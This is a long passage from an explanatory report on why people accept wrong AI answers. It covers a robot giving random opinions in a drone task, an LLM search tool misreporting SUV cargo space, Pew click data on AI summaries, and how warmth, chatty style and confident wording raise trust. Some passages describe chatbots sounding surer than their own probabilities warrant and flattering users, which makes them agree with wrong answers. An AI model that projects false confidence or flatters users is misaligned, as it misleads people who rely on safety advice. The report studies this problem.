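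Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so their data don't show how much each contributed. Marcoccia's participants had payment without feedback, and the payment improved their accuracy with AI by only five to seven points. The comparison is rough because Marcoccia's task included questions, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, that people can't answer by thinking harder. Still, it suggests that high stakes alone may not produce the improvement in experiment 3.

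### A robot that disagreed at random

In both of these projects, the AI's answer could arrive before the person had one. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked for the person's own answer first. Their participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking whether each contained enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or allies and rate their confidence.

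A robot then gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decisions were the participant's. Its opinions were actually random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time. The participant kept or changed their first answer, rated their confidence again, and decided whether to fire a missile. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

In the first experiment, 135 people in a laboratory changed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed with them. In the second, 423 people online did so in 67.3%. Participants almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed. Their accuracy in cases of disagreement fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. A human-looking robot was only slightly more persuasive than a box that displayed text.

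UC Merced's announcement, *Study* (2024), reports that "about two-thirds of people" let a robot change their minds. But the figure is the share of disagreements in which participants gave way. Each participant had about six disagreements and could give way on only some of them, so the percentage of people who gave way at least once must be at least as high, and may be much higher.

The confidence ratings are the most useful part of the study for understanding doubt:

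| After the robot disagreed, the participant | First experiment: confidence before and after | Second experiment: confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their answer | 66 → 56 | 67 → 59 |
| Changed their answer | 49 → 48 | 50 → 54 |

People who changed their answer to match the robot's had been less sure of their original answer than people who kept theirs. They were hardly any surer of the new answer after switching.

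### Three ways to end up accepting a wrong answer

A person may accept bad advice with or without doubting it. They may see a reason to disagree but think the AI is more likely to be right. With the carbon monoxide alarm, this would be a user who notices the headache but assumes the chatbot knows better. Doubt may also never form, because the person gets the answer before thinking about the question, as with a user who never thinks about the headache. Or the person may keep doubting the answer without acting on that doubt, like a user who goes back to bed and lies there worrying.

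The drone experiments rule out the second explanation for their participants, because they had all answered and rated their confidence before the robot spoke. The results fit the first explanation well. Participants deferred to the robot mostly when they were unsure, and in the second experiment they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small exploratory analysis of 27 participants solving reasoning puzzles. When the AI contradicted their first answer, participants adopted its answer 81.8% of the time if they had been least confident and 35.9% if they had been most confident.

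However, the drone experiments also support the third explanation, since people who had changed their answer still had about as much doubt as before. The two explanations are compatible, because a person who thinks the odds are about even can follow the robot's answer without coming to believe it. That is not foolish if they have to choose, but Holbrook's participants could withdraw whenever they were unsure. They were more reluctant to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, so the possibility of killing someone had some effect. Still, they often went ahead despite their doubt, which fits other evidence that people who merely suspect an error usually accept the answer.

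On the film questions, though, average confidence was 76, which doesn't look like people complying while in doubt, so the third explanation is probably wrong for most of Marcoccia's participants. It is harder to choose between the other two, because nobody recorded what participants thought before they saw the advice. The study with unsolicited advice might have helped, because if doubt needs a moment to form, people should decline less often when the answer is already there than when they have to request it. But the rates in the unpaid groups were 1% and 2%, which left almost no room for a difference to show.

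Payment raised the number of correct answers among people with AI, including in study 4, where they could not avoid seeing the AI's answer. People who had weighed their own answer against the AI's and thought the AI's more likely to be right would have had no reason to go back to their own when money was at stake. Some people must therefore have had usable knowledge that they did not use without payment. This suggests that their doubt had not formed, or had not seemed worth acting on, rather than that they had weighed it fairly and set it aside. It can explain only a minority of the answers, though, because most were still wrong even with payment.

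The order of information may also matter. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon, each with an AI summary of the reviews and some of the reviews. The summary had more influence on people who saw it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful even when the summary had influenced them more, so people may not notice when an early answer has shaped their opinion. But everyone had already rated the product from its description before seeing either source. The experiment therefore shows that advice has more influence when it comes before other evidence, but it doesn't show that advice prevents people from thinking of an objection.

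*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and reliance. Nearly all of the 18 studies it reviews measured reliance, but only two looked at scepticism. Researchers have mostly inferred changes in doubt from changes in behaviour, which can't distinguish between the three explanations because they all predict the same behaviour.

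An experiment could tell them apart only if it showed the advice to some people before they answered and to others afterwards, recorded confidence at each step, and let everyone decline to answer. Holbrook's experiment collected a first answer and both confidence ratings but didn't let people say "I don't know", while Marcoccia's allowed "I don't know" but didn't collect a first answer.

### Whether quizzes can predict behaviour in a real hazard

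One could object that these experiments have little to do with danger, because the participants were answering puzzles and trivia for small payments, and the researchers had rigged the adviser to be wrong far more often than a current chatbot would be.

The objection is partly right about the adviser. The experiments can't show whether access to AI leaves people better or worse off, because that depends on how often the AI is wrong. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, the models were often right, though all three failed to identify the make of car in an Italian comedy. With an adviser like that, people who stopped saying "I don't know" would mostly gain correct answers.

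But the rigging matters less for how people respond to a wrong answer. Participants didn't know the adviser was faulty, and a more reliable one would presumably give them even less reason to be suspicious. Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested this, but Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions from an aid that was usually right.

The low stakes are a more serious problem. Ten cents was a meaningful sum to Marcoccia's participants, whose basic pay was only 30 pence, but it doesn't compare to the risk of being poisoned. Since even ten cents made people somewhat more careful, it's reasonable to expect that fear would make them more careful still. How much more is unknown, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate from ten cents to a child's life.

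Holbrook and colleagues tried to get around this by making the stakes vivid. Before the simulation, they showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike, and urged them to treat the task as real. Participants said afterwards that they had taken it seriously, and their reluctance to switch to "enemy" supports this. In UC Merced's announcement, Holbrook suggests that the findings could apply to a paramedic deciding whom to treat first and, to some degree, to someone buying a home. But the task was still a memory test with imaginary victims, designed to be so hard that participants could not be sure what they had seen, while someone who has chest pain or smells gas in the kitchen often has better evidence.

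High stakes also matter only when the person has them in mind. Paying people for accuracy clearly increased "I don't know" answers only when a reminder of the payment appeared with every question. A worried person doesn't normally need a reminder, but a reassuring answer, such as the low-battery explanation, can make the stakes seem to disappear. That may make a false all-clear harder to resist than a wrong answer in a paid quiz, where the penalty stays on the screen regardless of the AI's answer.

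In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the people who resisted the chatbot best found out after every puzzle whether they had been right, but still followed more than half of its wrong answers. Users of safety advice rarely get such feedback.

Film trivia is nearly impossible to reason about, so people had little basis for doubting the AI's answer. The results may therefore exaggerate how readily people would give up a view based on something they can see or feel. The reasoning puzzles, however, were easy to check. Anyone can work out in a few seconds that a 10-cent ball and a bat costing a dollar more come to $1.20, yet most people who asked the chatbot accepted its wrong answers, so difficulty of checking can't be the whole explanation.

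No quiz reproduces the consequences of saying "I don't know" about a real danger. In Marcoccia's experiments, a person who declined to answer moved on to the next question. At home, someone who is unsure about an alarm must still either stay inside or go out. Suspending judgement about the danger then means taking a precaution, such as leaving the house or calling the gas company, and losing sleep and possibly being embarrassed as a result. None of these experiments measured how often people would do this. They might do it less often than they leave a quiz question blank, because it is more trouble, or more often, because they are frightened.

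## Why people stop searching after the first answer

Someone who is unsure about an alarm can keep looking for information by asking the chatbot again, finding the manufacturer's instructions or ringing the fire service. Because there is always more to read, people need some way of deciding that they know enough. Psychologists proposed several such stopping rules long before chatbots existed, and these rules help to explain why people so often stop searching after one fluent answer.

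### Stopping rules

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described the best-known rule for when to stop searching in the 1950s and called it satisficing. A satisficer compares options one at a time with a minimum standard and takes the first that meets it, as a house-hunter might buy the first affordable house with three bedrooms. Simon thought people had little choice, since comparing every option would take more time and memory than anyone has. The standard can drop when acceptable options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find.

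For a factual question, "good enough" has to mean something like "sure enough". Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, developed in the 1980s, makes this explicit. In the model, people compare how confident they are with how confident they want to be, and put in more effort only while there is a gap:

gap = sufficiency threshold − current confidence

The sufficiency threshold is the level of confidence at which a person feels sure enough to stop searching. People first try to reach it with little effort, using cues such as whether the speaker sounds like an expert, and examine the content itself only if those cues don't make them confident enough. They will therefore search for longer if something raises the threshold, such as more serious consequences for a mistake, or lowers their confidence.

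In 1999 Robert Griffin, Sharon Dunwoody and Kurt Neuwirth built the same threshold into their risk information seeking and processing model, but based it on knowledge instead of confidence, which Chaiken had used. Researchers ask people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they know about a risk and how much they would need to know to deal with it. The model predicts that people will search harder when the gap between the two ratings is larger. Worry widens the gap, and so does feeling that family or friends expect one to be well informed. But people also have to believe that they can find and understand the information they lack.

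People also stop searching because of the need for closure, the desire for a definite answer instead of uncertainty. A wrong answer can satisfy this need as well as a right one. In 1996, Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster described how it makes people seize on an early answer and then freeze, holding on to it when new information arrives. Time pressure, tiredness and noise strengthen the need, while expecting to have to justify a decision weakens it.

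Suppose the user whose carbon monoxide alarm sounded at two in the morning wants to be 90% sure the house is safe before going back to bed. The alarm has stopped, but they don't know why it went off, so they are only 50% sure. The chatbot says the battery is flat, their confidence rises to 92%, and they stop searching, although the air in the house hasn't changed. The answer can also lower the confidence they require, perhaps to 60%, because a flat battery seems much less serious than a poisonous gas. If the user thought of the headache, their confidence might fall, perhaps to 30%, giving them reason to keep searching. But a tired person in a cold hallway also has good reason to want the question settled, apart from any relief at the good news.

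These numbers are invented, but confidence jumped similarly in Marcoccia's experiments with film questions, even though most of the AI's answers were wrong. The sufficiency threshold is a level of felt confidence, so using it to decide when to stop searching is reliable only to the extent that people's confidence matches their accuracy.

The theories also fit any outcome a little too easily, since one can say the gap closed whenever someone stops searching and stayed open whenever they continue. A fairer test would change only people's confidence and check whether they search again. An experiment on car shopping came close to this.

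### Choosing between two cars

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary search engine with an LLM tool in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. The results first appeared in a 2023 preprint, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, with the same main figures.

The researchers recruited 90 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each $4 regardless of how well they did. Participants imagined they ran a delivery business in a city. They had to choose the SUV with more cargo space relative to its length from each of five pairs. One group had a search engine that returned links. The other had a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in prose but could not use earlier questions as context. Everyone had to search at least once per pair and could search up to ten times.

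The last pair was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because the tool tended to get its cargo space wrong. The instructions specified the space with the rear seats folded down, but the tool often gave the space with them up, so the SUV with the most room appeared to have the least.

| | Search engine | LLM tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
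| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct, first four pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct, last pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the search experience (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

People with the LLM tool asked for more in each query, often the whole comparison at once. On the first four pairs, they chose about as well as the other group in half the time, but on the last pair they did far worse. The two groups still rated the reliability of their results about equally, which suggests that people with the LLM tool hadn't noticed anything wrong.

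According to the query records, 27 of the 51 people with the LLM tool received a wrong answer about the last pair, and all 27 made the wrong choice, so overreliance as this report defines it was 100%. The other 24 received correct answers and chose correctly. The group's 47% accuracy therefore reflects how often people happened to ask in a way that avoided the mistake, not how often they caught it. Of the 30 who sent only one query, 23 got a wrong answer, and most of these had pasted in the question from the instructions. Most of the seven who got a right answer had put the question in their own words.

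Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again. According to the preprint, the figure was abnormally small for such a vehicle, which should have been a warning, though someone who has never loaded a 4Runner may not know what to expect. Eleven people sent four or more queries, and all of them chose correctly. Every answer they received was right, so they weren't checking a suspicious one. Presumably they had asked for each measurement separately.

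People with the search engine didn't search for long either, so the difference between 93% and 47% shouldn't be attributed to stopping early. Many stopped at a page that compared the two cars and gave the measurements, and they did well because the page was right. The researchers never gave them a wrong first page, so the experiment can't show whether they would have looked at another.

Participants were paid a flat rate, which also gave them little reason to check, and Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that some may have thought their job was to repeat the tool's answer. They ran the experiment in spring 2023 with a model that neither searched the web nor cited sources, and a current chatbot would be much less likely to confuse the two cargo figures. The experiment is therefore no guide to how often chatbots are wrong, but it is still evidence of how people respond when a chatbot gives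 them a wrong answer.

### Marking the doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, the researchers gave people a reason to doubt the tool. An LLM calculates a probability for each small piece of text it produces, and the researchers used these probabilities to colour the measurements in the tool's answers. Numbers with a probability of 50% or less appeared in red. One group of participants saw only the red colouring, another also saw the more probable numbers in green, and a control group saw plain text. The experiment had 120 participants and used three pairs of cars, and the tool was again prone to error on the last pair.

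On that pair, 26% of the control group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red numbers and 58% of those who saw red and green. The improvement came mainly from second queries. Among people who put the whole comparison into their first query, only 2 of 19 in the control group asked a meaningful further question, although all 19 had got a wrong answer. In the coloured groups, 15 of 31 asked one. Colouring led to less extra checking on the previous pair, where the tool was right and 5 of 24 people in the coloured groups asked again.

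This is the best evidence here for the sufficiency threshold. A second query took the same effort in every group, and everyone earned a flat $5. The coloured groups differed only in having a visible reason to doubt the number, and many of them kept searching. But even with the colouring, about half of those who had asked for the whole comparison stopped at the first answer.

A second query was also unusually likely to return the right figure, because the researchers had given the model the true measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair. A real chatbot may repeat its mistake, and asking it again would then leave the person wrong and more confident.

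The colours may not work as well today. The researchers had to use GPT-3, an even older model, because GPT-3.5's probabilities were not available. A model's probabilities are also an imperfect guide to whether a statement is true, and training on human preferences can make them less reliable. An error with a high probability would have appeared in green, which might discourage people from checking it. Red alone worked nearly as well as red and green together, so designers could leave out the green with little loss.

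### When checking takes less work

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong answers partly by choice, because checking takes effort and accepting the answer doesn't. This is the same trade-off as in the rule for when a check is worth making, but people seem to make it without calculating.

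The five studies, with 731 participants, used on-screen mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested one exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people who saw the route could check the suggestion by following the line instead of solving the maze.

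People who saw only a suggestion accepted more wrong ones in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Drawing the route made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where it saved the most work. A written version of the route ("left, up, right, up") was no better than no explanation, probably because following it was almost as tedious as solving the maze. In the most obvious version of the drawn route, the line changed colour after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong suggestions.

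In the fourth study, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last study, the researchers measured how much people valued an explanation by offering less pay for mazes that came with one. On average, people gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a drawn route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one.

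A chatbot's explanation is usually hard for the user to check. When a carbon monoxide alarm beeps, the chatbot may give sensible reasons for blaming the battery, but the user would have to learn how these alarms work to check them. A line saying that four short beeps mean carbon monoxide would be easier to check, because the user could compare it with what they had just heard.

None of the 27 people with a wrong cargo figure spent a few seconds on another query, which is odd if easy checks reduce overreliance. One explanation is that the effort a check takes matters only once the check seems worth making. Vasconcelos's participants had practised with the AI beforehand and had seen it fail on two mazes out of ten, so they knew it made mistakes. The car shoppers in the first experiment had spent four rounds with a tool that seemed to work, and they had no bonus to lose.

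People at home are in some ways more like the car shoppers, since many have had useful answers from a chatbot and few have discovered a bad one. Real danger should make checking seem more worthwhile, as the larger bonus did. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that they tested only low stakes, and that a maze has a definite solution anyone can see. The route drawn on the maze also exposed every error, which few explanations of a symptom or a smell could do.

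### What searchers do after an AI summary

Participants in these experiments searched because researchers told them to, whereas browsing records show what people do when they have their own questions. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) followed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. Google placed an AI summary on the results page for 18% of their 68,879 searches. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

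Google objected that the Pew study had "a flawed methodology" and an unrepresentative set of searches, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The method does have weak points. Pew checked for summaries by rerunning the March searches in April, so some people may have seen a different page originally. "Ending a session" only meant leaving the browser for at least five seconds, so it would count someone who put down the laptop to look at the boiler.

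Summaries also appear more often for some kinds of search, especially questions, and people might leave sooner after those anyway. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data to account for search wording and individual habits. The differences remained, though they do not claim that the summaries caused them. Their coefficients imply that a summary was associated with about 60% higher odds of ending the session after a simple keyword search, but only 20–30% higher odds after a question. Most safety searches are probably questions, so Pew's headline figure may exaggerate how much a summary shortens them.

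A later experiment does show cause and effect, at least for clicks. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) gave American volunteers a browser extension that secretly removed the AI summaries for some of them and left the page unchanged for others. Among searches that triggered a summary, 72% led to no click on an outside website, not counting advertisements, when people could see the summary, compared with 54% when the extension hid it. Agarwal and Sen later revised this relative increase from 33% to 34.5%. For searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved alike, as expected.

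People who saw the summaries did not search more often to make up for the pages they hadn't opened. They were also no happier with their searches than the people without summaries, over 95% of whom hadn't noticed a change or weren't sure. The summaries therefore seem to have replaced some reading without making the search feel any better. It is unclear whether this did harm, because neither study recorded whether the summaries were right or what people did next. Some searches don't require a second page, such as looking up the boiling point of water.

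An AI answer doesn't always end the search, though. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 readers of *The Washington Post*. When they searched the newspaper's archive, some saw the usual list of articles and others saw an AI answer above it. Those with AI answers made 29% more searches. They opened fewer articles per search but slightly more in total. In both groups, about 21% of searches ended the session.

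The results may differ because people read news partly out of curiosity, and an answer about one event can prompt a question about another. A person with an alarm has one question and stops when it seems settled. The extra searches may also have been about new subjects rather than checks on earlier answers. Lee and colleagues found that readers' attention spread over a wider range of topics, and they did not measure whether anyone doubted an answer. All the articles came from one newspaper, so a second search was unlikely to find a source with a very different view.

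### What one merged answer removes

An AI answer also changes what people see before they decide whether to stop. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, describe a shift from reading one or several pages to receiving a single answer assembled from them. The answer can draw on tens of sources, according to *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025). This saves people a lot of work, but as Spatharioti and colleagues point out, a list of results lets them see whether the sources agree and who published each one.

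Disagreement between sources is useful because it lowers confidence without requiring expertise. A person who knows nothing about carbon monoxide can still notice that two official pages give different instructions. In Chaiken's model, the conflict reopens the gap between how confident people are and how confident they want to be, much as a red number did for the car shoppers.

Official advice on carbon monoxide alarms conflicts, at least on the surface. CPSC tells everyone to leave the house, while Madison tells some residents to open the windows and call the gas company. A user who saw both in a list of results might open the pages to decide which to follow, and find that Madison's advice applies only to people without symptoms. That would make them think about their headache again. A merged answer might instead recommend opening the windows and calling the gas company if the alarm sounds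 again, which reads smoothly but omits the crucial condition about symptoms.

Merging doesn't have to do this. A good answer could begin with the question of whether anyone in the house has a headache, and would then serve the user better than two pages they had to reconcile at two in the morning. But the user can't tell from a smooth answer whether the sources agreed or the system left out a disagreement. Lee and colleagues warn that summaries may omit qualifications or obscure disagreement even when they cover a wide range of topics. Links to the sources let users find the disagreement, but people in Pew's data hardly ever opened them.

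Lists of links can also mislead people, because several pages may repeat the same mistake and appear to agree. People also can't notice a conflict on pages they never open. Even without an AI summary, Pew found that people clicked a search result in only 15% of visits, so the disagreement would often have to be visible in the few lines of text under each link. None of these studies varied the amount of visible disagreement while keeping the rest of the answer the same. The car experiment shows that a sign of doubt can send people back to search, but it is still unknown whether a conflict between two sources would do so as reliably as a number in red.

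## Why an AI answer seems authoritative

A person who wants to be 90% sure before they stop searching can reach that confidence through better evidence or through a more convincing presentation of the evidence they already have. In Chaiken's model, people use easy cues first, such as an expert manner, and a chatbot's answer provides several at once. It comes from a machine, addresses the user's exact question, is usually friendly, runs to several confident paragraphs and may carry the name of a hospital or a shop.

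Researchers have tested these cues one by one, but mostly by asking people how credible they found the answer. For safety, it matters more whether people checked it. Someone who suspects a gas leak can ring the gas company or go back to bed regardless of how they rated the answer.

### The source label

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "machine heuristic" for the assumptions people make when they know they are dealing with a machine. The positive version is that machines are more objective and accurate than people. *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) defines the negative version as the belief that machines are mechanistic and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The label "AI" could therefore raise or lower trust, depending on the question.

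Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested how 1,502 American adults responded to the same health advice when it was attributed to different sources. Participants read conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from Nurse Dobson, a registered nurse answering through a patient portal, others that it came from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and others that it came from ChatGPT.

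One conversation was about eating eggs with high cholesterol and another was about going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. In both, some participants saw advice that matched common expectations, while others saw accurate advice that sounded wrong. They then rated how credible the advice was and said whether the person should follow it.

| | Credibility (1 to 5) | Should the person follow it? (1 = definitely no, 4 = definitely yes) |
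|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Intuitive advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Counterintuitive advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

The human label raised ratings of both the advice's credibility and whether the person should follow it, but the specialist AI label did no better than "ChatGPT". Landrum and colleagues conclude that the content of the advice mattered more than its source. This holds for whether the person should follow the advice, where the effect size was 0.05 for intuitiveness and 0.01 for source, but not for credibility, where both were 0.03.

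Intuitiveness affected credibility more in the chest-pain conversation (0.48 points) than in the one about eggs (0.20). But the intuitive advice about chest pain was to seek emergency care, while the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux, because the details made a heart attack unlikely. The ratings therefore can't show whether people distrusted the acid reflux advice because it was surprising or because it was reassuring. Distrust of reassuring advice would be encouraging for safety, but if the surprise was the reason, people may readily accept a flat battery as the explanation for a carbon monoxide alarm, because it is both reassuring and what they would expect.

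A label can also change how people rate AI-written advice. In the 2026 experiment *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, participants rated the quality of the same AI-written advice a little under half a standard deviation higher when it was labelled "Expert" than when it had no label. Like Landrum's experiment, this one measured ratings, not whether people checked the advice. The evidence on how people use labelled advice is mixed. Logg's participants gave more weight to an algorithm's advice, while Pearson's followed AI and human predictions about equally.

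### Conversational style

Liao and Sundar found that people considered false information more credible when it was written in a more conversational style. Their 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one question from a prepared list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that one answer said ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

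The researchers explain this by the negative machine heuristic. A chatty reply doesn't seem mechanical, so users are less likely to have their usual reservations about machines. In an earlier conference abstract about the experiment, Liao and Sundar instead attributed the effect to the "social presence heuristic", roughly the feeling of dealing with a person. The two explanations are compatible, but why the effect occurs is less well established than the effect itself.

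The experiment also tested a verification tool that let people see whether evidence backed the answer. One group had to click a button to check before continuing, and another could click it if they wanted. A third group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, and a fourth had no tool. Nearly half of the people with the optional button used it. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and the icon alone did not lower it.

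Nearly half of those who had the button clicked it, a high rate compared with the 1% of visits in which Google users opened a source cited in an AI summary. The button was easy to see, and people who believe they are testing a product may try its buttons out of curiosity. Even so, more than half left a false health claim unchecked when checking took one click. Those who clicked may also have been more suspicious to begin with, so the tool may explain only part of their lower trust.

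Liao and Sundar report that conversational style affects credibility, which doesn't establish that people check a chatty answer less. Other work suggests that the style may also affect judgement. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an experiment by Anderl and colleagues in which people found information more credible, and were worse at detecting inaccuracies, when it was presented in a conversation rather than in static text.

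### Warmth

Yazan and colleagues recorded what 199 participants checked when answering six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. One question was which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The chatbot's answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, but the correct answer was the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India in the late nineteenth century.

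Some participants used a neutral chatbot. The others saw the same answers in a warmer style, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Participants earned 10 pence for each question they answered correctly.

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it. Someone with a 35% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 53% chance of accepting it from the warm one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth sways people who are unsure because their sources conflict, and stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was almost as large (0.66, compared with 0.72 for wrong ones) and narrowly missed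 significance. A simpler reading is that warmth makes people agree more in general. It would then raise overreliance and lower underreliance, the opposite of what a general warning does.

Warmth did not clearly change how often people visited other websites, used other AI tools or asked the chatbot follow-up questions. People seem to have agreed more with the warm chatbot while checking its answers about as much. Their accuracy didn't clearly fall either, perhaps because some who accepted its wrong answers would otherwise have picked one of the other two wrong options. The chatbots also differed only modestly in warmth. Participants rated even the neutral one 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

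Checking was mostly a personal habit. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other sources, but low trust may be partly a result of checking rather than its cause. The researchers measured trust after the task, when people who had checked might have found up to three mistakes by the chatbot.

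People who habitually consulted other AI tools tended to give better answers, but those who habitually visited ordinary websites didn't. The choice of questions may explain this, because the researchers took the wrong options from common misleading search results.

### A scientific tone

A formal tone can also make a chatbot sound authoritative. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) had 57 people go through a scripted chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health. The chatbot had a friendly version with emojis and jokes, and a scientific version with statistics and technical terms. One of its three replies contained a factual error. Each reply had two links to pages with accurate information, but 38 of the 57 people never opened one.

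As the researchers had predicted, people loaded the source pages less often with the scientific version. This result measures checking itself, which most of the evidence on these cues does not, but it is fragile. Four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each, and in such a small sample they could account for much of the difference. The counts also varied far more than the statistical model assumed, which makes chance differences look more convincing. The style alone did not clearly change how many different links people opened.

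The pattern also reversed among people with low health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information), who checked sources more with the scientific version. They may have found it harder to understand and gone to the sources for help. If so, a plain and friendly answer could give some of the people who most need a second source less reason to look for one. Trust in the chatbot and agreement with it did not differ clearly between the two versions.

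The links may have made the chatbot seem more authoritative even when nobody opened them. Some participants said they trusted the chatbot more because of the sources, although they hadn't used them.

### An organisation's name

When a chatbot appears on the website of a hospital or a boiler manufacturer, users may reasonably assume that the organisation stands behind its answers. A tribunal took that view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. It rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. Users may therefore be able to hold an organisation responsible for a wrong answer, but they can't assume an answer is right because it appears under the organisation's name.

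Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research on AI advisers that organisations offer to customers, patients and others. They found few direct studies of how consumers respond when these advisers give false answers, and they describe the effect of a branded interface as "understudied". Most of their evidence comes from related settings, such as quizzes and product searches, so it is unclear whether people check a hospital's chatbot less than one without a familiar name.

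In one experiment, attributing a chatbot to an official source seems to have helped people resist its wrong answers. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes how Indian community health workers responded to chatbots with different introductions. In clear-cut cases, they followed 84.7% of the right answers and 58.7% of the wrong ones overall. With a chatbot presented as the health department's, they followed 90.5% of the right answers and only 9.1% of the wrong ones.

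The second pair of figures may rest on very few answers, since one wrong answer out of eleven would give 9.1%. It is also unclear why the health department's name should help people spot mistakes. The workers may have compared the answers with what the department had taught them, and if so, the name would help members of the public without that training much less. The percentages measure only which answers the workers followed, not whether the official name made anyone check more.

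### Confident wording and length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the probability a model assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see, with the confidence people had in that answer after reading only the model's explanation. Across the main experiments, 301 people judged answers to trivia or to difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history. The researchers chose questions across the range of the models' confidence, so only 50–63% of the answers were right.

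Between a right answer and a wrong one, the model had assigned the higher probability to the right one about 75–78% of the time. People who read the model's ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model's probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but its explanations conveyed little of it. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

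In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the answers. Each answer began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and had a long explanation, a short one or none. For one model, the typical long answer had 115 words and the typical short one had 34. People's confidence closely followed the wording and also rose with length, but longer explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

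People's sensitivity to wording could be useful if the wording matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by analysing only the cases where the two matched, such as when an answer began "I am not sure" and the model's confidence was low. People's confidence then matched the answers' accuracy more closely, but their choices didn't improve because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

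However, a person facing a real hazard can take precautions without knowing the answer, so an honest expression of doubt may be more useful than it was in the quiz.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound surer than they should. First, people prefer detailed explanations, so training on human preferences may reward answers that are too convincing. Second, once a model has given an answer, the text that follows tends to support it, much as people find reasons for a choice they have already made. The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are all old now, so the size of the gap may have changed.

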